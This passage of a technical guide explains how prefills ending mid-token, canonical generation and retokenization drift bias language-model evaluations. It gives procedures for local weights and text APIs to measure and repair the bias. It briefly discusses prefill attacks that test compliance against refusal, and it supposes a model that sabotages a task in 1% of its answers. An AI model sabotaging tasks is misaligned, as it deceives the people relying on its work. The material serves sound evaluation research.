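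Canonical generation does little harm in ordinary use. Chatzi and colleagues tested it on German translations by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the average quality score was 0.70 with it and 0.72 without it. Vieira and colleagues found that a similar method slightly improved how well Llama 3.1 8B predicted Wikipedia text. Neither experiment used prefills that stopped inside a token.

With such a prefill, canonical generation forbids the natural continuation. OLMo 2 would normally continue "Hello wor" with "ld" in about 1 in 2,000 samples, but under canonical generation it never does.

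The model can't get around the ban by spelling the word with other tokens, because the only canonical sequence for "Hello world" doesn't begin with the prefill's tokens. Adding more tokens can't make a non-canonical sequence canonical either, which Chatzi and colleagues prove for BPE, Unigram and WordPiece.

Vieira and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own method, where the sampler can get "stuck with a bad string prefix" that it chose earlier. Rejection sampling avoids this by starting again, but restarting from the end of a bad prefill doesn't help, because the problem is already in the context. The software has to go back into the prefill, as token healing and ByteSampler do. Once either has repaired the ending, canonical generation no longer blocks the natural continuation.

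### Measuring what an ending excludes

The joint test gives a yes or no for one continuation at a time. An evaluator who can read the next-token distribution can also estimate how much probability the forced boundary excludes in total:

1. Remove the last token of the prefill and note its text, r.
2. Run the model on the remaining tokens.
3. Add up the probabilities of all next tokens that begin with r, including r itself.
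4. Work out what share of that total belongs to tokens longer than r.

excluded share = P(tokens that extend r) / P(all tokens that begin with r)

If the prefill in the two-letter language is "A", removing its only token leaves the start of the text, where the tokens A and AB each have probability 1/4. Only AB extends the removed letter, so the excluded share is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. This matches the earlier result that B should follow "A" half the time but never does under ordinary sampling.

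For GPT-2 and the proverb with a trailing space, the excluded share is at least 98%, because the removed text is a space and the single token " one" has a probability of 0.98.

The excluded share also limits how wrong a measured rate can be. Call the share e, and suppose the evaluator measures how often a model complies after a prefill:

true rate = (1 − e) × measured rate + e × rate among the excluded answers

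The rate among the excluded answers is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the measured rate can't differ from the true one by more than e, apart from sampling error. In the earlier invented example with a full stop, the model would comply 60% of the time and the boundary removed 90% of its refusals, so the excluded share was 36% and the measured compliance rate was 94%. From those last two numbers, an evaluator could conclude that the true rate was between 60% and 96%.

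This formula is derived from the string probabilities, not from experiments. It applies when the evaluator samples from the model's unmodified distribution. If the evaluator always picks the most likely token instead, a small change in probability can change the whole answer.

A result can be right even if the excluded share is large, because the excluded answers might comply as often as the others. A small share is more reassuring for common behaviours than for rare ones. If a model sabotages a task in 1% of its answers and the excluded share is also 1%, the excluded answers could include every case of sabotage.

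As with token healing, backing up one token isn't enough when the prefill's canonical coverings differ before the last token. For " natural language processin", removing "in" leaves " process" in place, so the calculation never considers the single token " processing". The evaluator has to remove both tokens and use the general formula:

excluded share = 1 − P(prefill's own tokens) / P(prefill's text)

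Both probabilities are calculated from the same earlier point, and the denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all canonical coverings. Based on figures from Xu and colleagues, the excluded share is at least 99.998%.

In English text, backing up to the start of the last word, including its leading space, is usually enough. Runs of digits, spaces or line breaks may require going further. Hayase and colleagues showed that for BPE the coverings differ only near the end, so a long prefill doesn't require backing up further than a short one.

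### Retokenization drift

Even a prefill with a safe ending can reach the model as different tokens from the ones the evaluator checked. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* calls this problem "retokenization drift". It arises when software turns a model's tokens into text, stores the text and later encodes it again. The article is about reinforcement learning, where a model should learn from the exact tokens it generated. A multi-step evaluation has the same problem whenever it sends an earlier answer back to the model as text.

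Drift can occur because a word can have several tokenizations. In vLLM's example, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". Re-encoding can also merge tokens. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* describes " Ski" and "nny" becoming the single token " Skinny".

Tool calls are another source of token mismatches. A tool call is a structured command to outside software, often written in JSON. The server reads the command into a data structure and writes it out again for the next prompt. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* shows an example in which the model wrote a command without spaces after colons and commas, but the rewritten version had them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) warns that this step can also repair invalid syntax. In an evaluation, that could hide the model's mistake.

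Chat templates can also change the text. According to LMSYS, the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning that comes before the last user message. If a researcher edits a model's chain of thought and then asks for the final answer in a new user message, the template may remove the edited reasoning before the model reads it. The edit would then have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

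Keeping the original token IDs avoids the problem of re-encoding. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the IDs of both the prompt and the answer if a request sets return_token_ids to true. But *Polar* (2026) notes that a provider may return text or a parsed tool call instead of exact token IDs.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends that you "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." Under this rule, the software keeps the model's original tokens and encodes only new messages. It may decode the model's tokens to read a tool call, but it never encodes that text again.

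Joins between chat messages are usually safe, but they can still omit small parts of the chat template. For example, Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-turn marker, but its template puts a line break after that marker. LMSYS's software therefore adds the missing line break before it appends the next message.

Edits inside a message need more care because they create two joins. The researcher can keep the original IDs before and after the edit, encode the replacement, and run the pairwise test at both joins. If either join fails the test, the researcher can move it to the nearest safe boundary and encode everything between the two joins as one string.

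The saved IDs also have to be the ones the model read. If a server re-encoded an earlier answer before the model continued, and the evaluator later puts the original IDs back into the log, the log shows a prompt that the model never received. *Agent Lightning v1.0* warns about this mistake in training. NVIDIA's fix avoids the mistake by restoring the original IDs inside the server before the model writes its next message.

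Some comparison tools ignore these differences on purpose. LMSYS's checker compares the special tokens in two transcripts and then the text between them, so passages with the same text but different tokens pass. That works for finding template errors, but an evaluator looking for drift has to compare the token IDs.

### How often re-encoding changes the tokens

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how often re-encoding a model's own output changes its token IDs. They gave four models 256 prompts in each of three settings and sampled eight answers per prompt. They then decoded each answer, encoded it again and compared the IDs. The table shows the share of answers in which at least one token changed.

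| Model | Three-digit addition | Maths word problems | Word problems with a chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Re-encoding changed at most 5.2% of answers and 0.08% of tokens in any setting. Affected answers had an average of 2.6 changed tokens. Of the 274 places where the tokens differed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens in 65, and split tokens in 8.

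These answers were in English and at most 200 tokens long. Drift may be more common in other languages. On German maths problems, Chatzi and colleagues found non-canonical tokens in 22% of answers from a Llama model and 29% of those from a Qwen model. The two studies used different models and settings, so language may not explain the whole gap.

The audit suggests that re-encoding an unedited English transcript will rarely do much damage, but it doesn't show that edits are safe. Dong and Qin's audit covered text that a model had written without interruption, whereas an edit forces a token boundary at a point the researcher chose. Suppose a researcher edits 1,000 chains of thought, each 500 tokens long, and every edit leaves one odd token just before the model continues. Only 0.2% of the tokens are odd, but every continuation starts right after one.

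Another of Dong and Qin's tests comes closer to an edit. It used worked maths solutions in which a calculator supplies some of the results, creating boundaries where the model's text stops and the calculator's begins. Encoding the two pieces together instead of separately changed the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In all 19 cases, the equals sign merged with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the next piece. These changes were rare because few pieces began with either character. They could be far more common in an experiment whose inserted text always started with a minus sign.

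The position of the unusual token may also matter. Dong and Qin found that splitting an early token in each answer changed a training update 1.65 times as much as splitting a late one. This doesn't show how position affects a model's next token, because the experiment measured training and the early and late tokens were different words.

### A procedure for local weights

An evaluator who runs the model locally can check a prefill or an edit in this order:

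1. Build the complete prompt with the chat template and decode the final token IDs. Confirm that the prefill or edited reasoning is still there and that the turn is open.
2. Run the round trip on the text between special tokens. If the prompt deliberately keeps non-canonical tokens that the model wrote, confirm that these are the only differences.
3. Sample some answers from an earlier safe boundary to see how the model naturally continues. Run the joint test on those continuations, and on every allowed answer if the test has a fixed list. Include both refusals and compliant answers in a safety test.
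4. Calculate the excluded share, backing up far enough to include every canonical covering. Do this for each item if the prefills have different endings.
5. If the share is large enough to affect the conclusion, move the ending to a safe boundary or repair it with exact conditioning. Token healing is a simpler option when one step back is enough.
6. Run the original and repaired versions with the same sampling settings. For an edited chain of thought, also run a null edit.
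7. Save the exact token IDs that the model read and wrote.

The write-up should give the exact prefill, including spaces and line breaks, along with the model, tokenizer and template versions. It should also report the last few tokens before the boundary, the range of excluded shares, the repair method, the sampling settings, and the results with and without the repair. If space is short, the most useful number is the difference between the results with and without the repair, because it measures how much the boundary affected that experiment.

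### A procedure for a text API

An evaluator who only receives text can't inspect the next-token distribution, but can still reduce the risk:

1. Confirm that the API continues the supplied text instead of starting a new turn.
2. End the prefill after a complete word, with no trailing space. In languages without spaces, and in code, this isn't enough to make the ending safe.
3. If the provider has published the tokenizer, run the joint test locally on likely continuations.
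4. If not, check whether joining the prefill and a likely continuation lowers the API's token count, as in *TokEval*. Allow for any tokens the API adds to each message.
5. Repeat the test using rejection sampling from an earlier safe boundary, and compare the answers it keeps with the answers to the full prefill.
6. If too few answers begin with the removed text, try several endings with nearly the same meaning and check whether the result changes.

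Equal token counts don't prove that a boundary is safe. In Dong and Qin's audit, about a quarter of the differences (65 of 274) left the number of tokens unchanged.

If the tokenizer is public, you can also estimate the excluded share from the answers kept in step 5. The estimate is the fraction of those answers that fail the joint test with the full prefill. If 30 of 100 fail, the excluded share is about 30%.

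The write-up should give the model name and test date, the exact strings, the token counts, and the results for each ending. It should also state which token boundaries the evaluator could not check.
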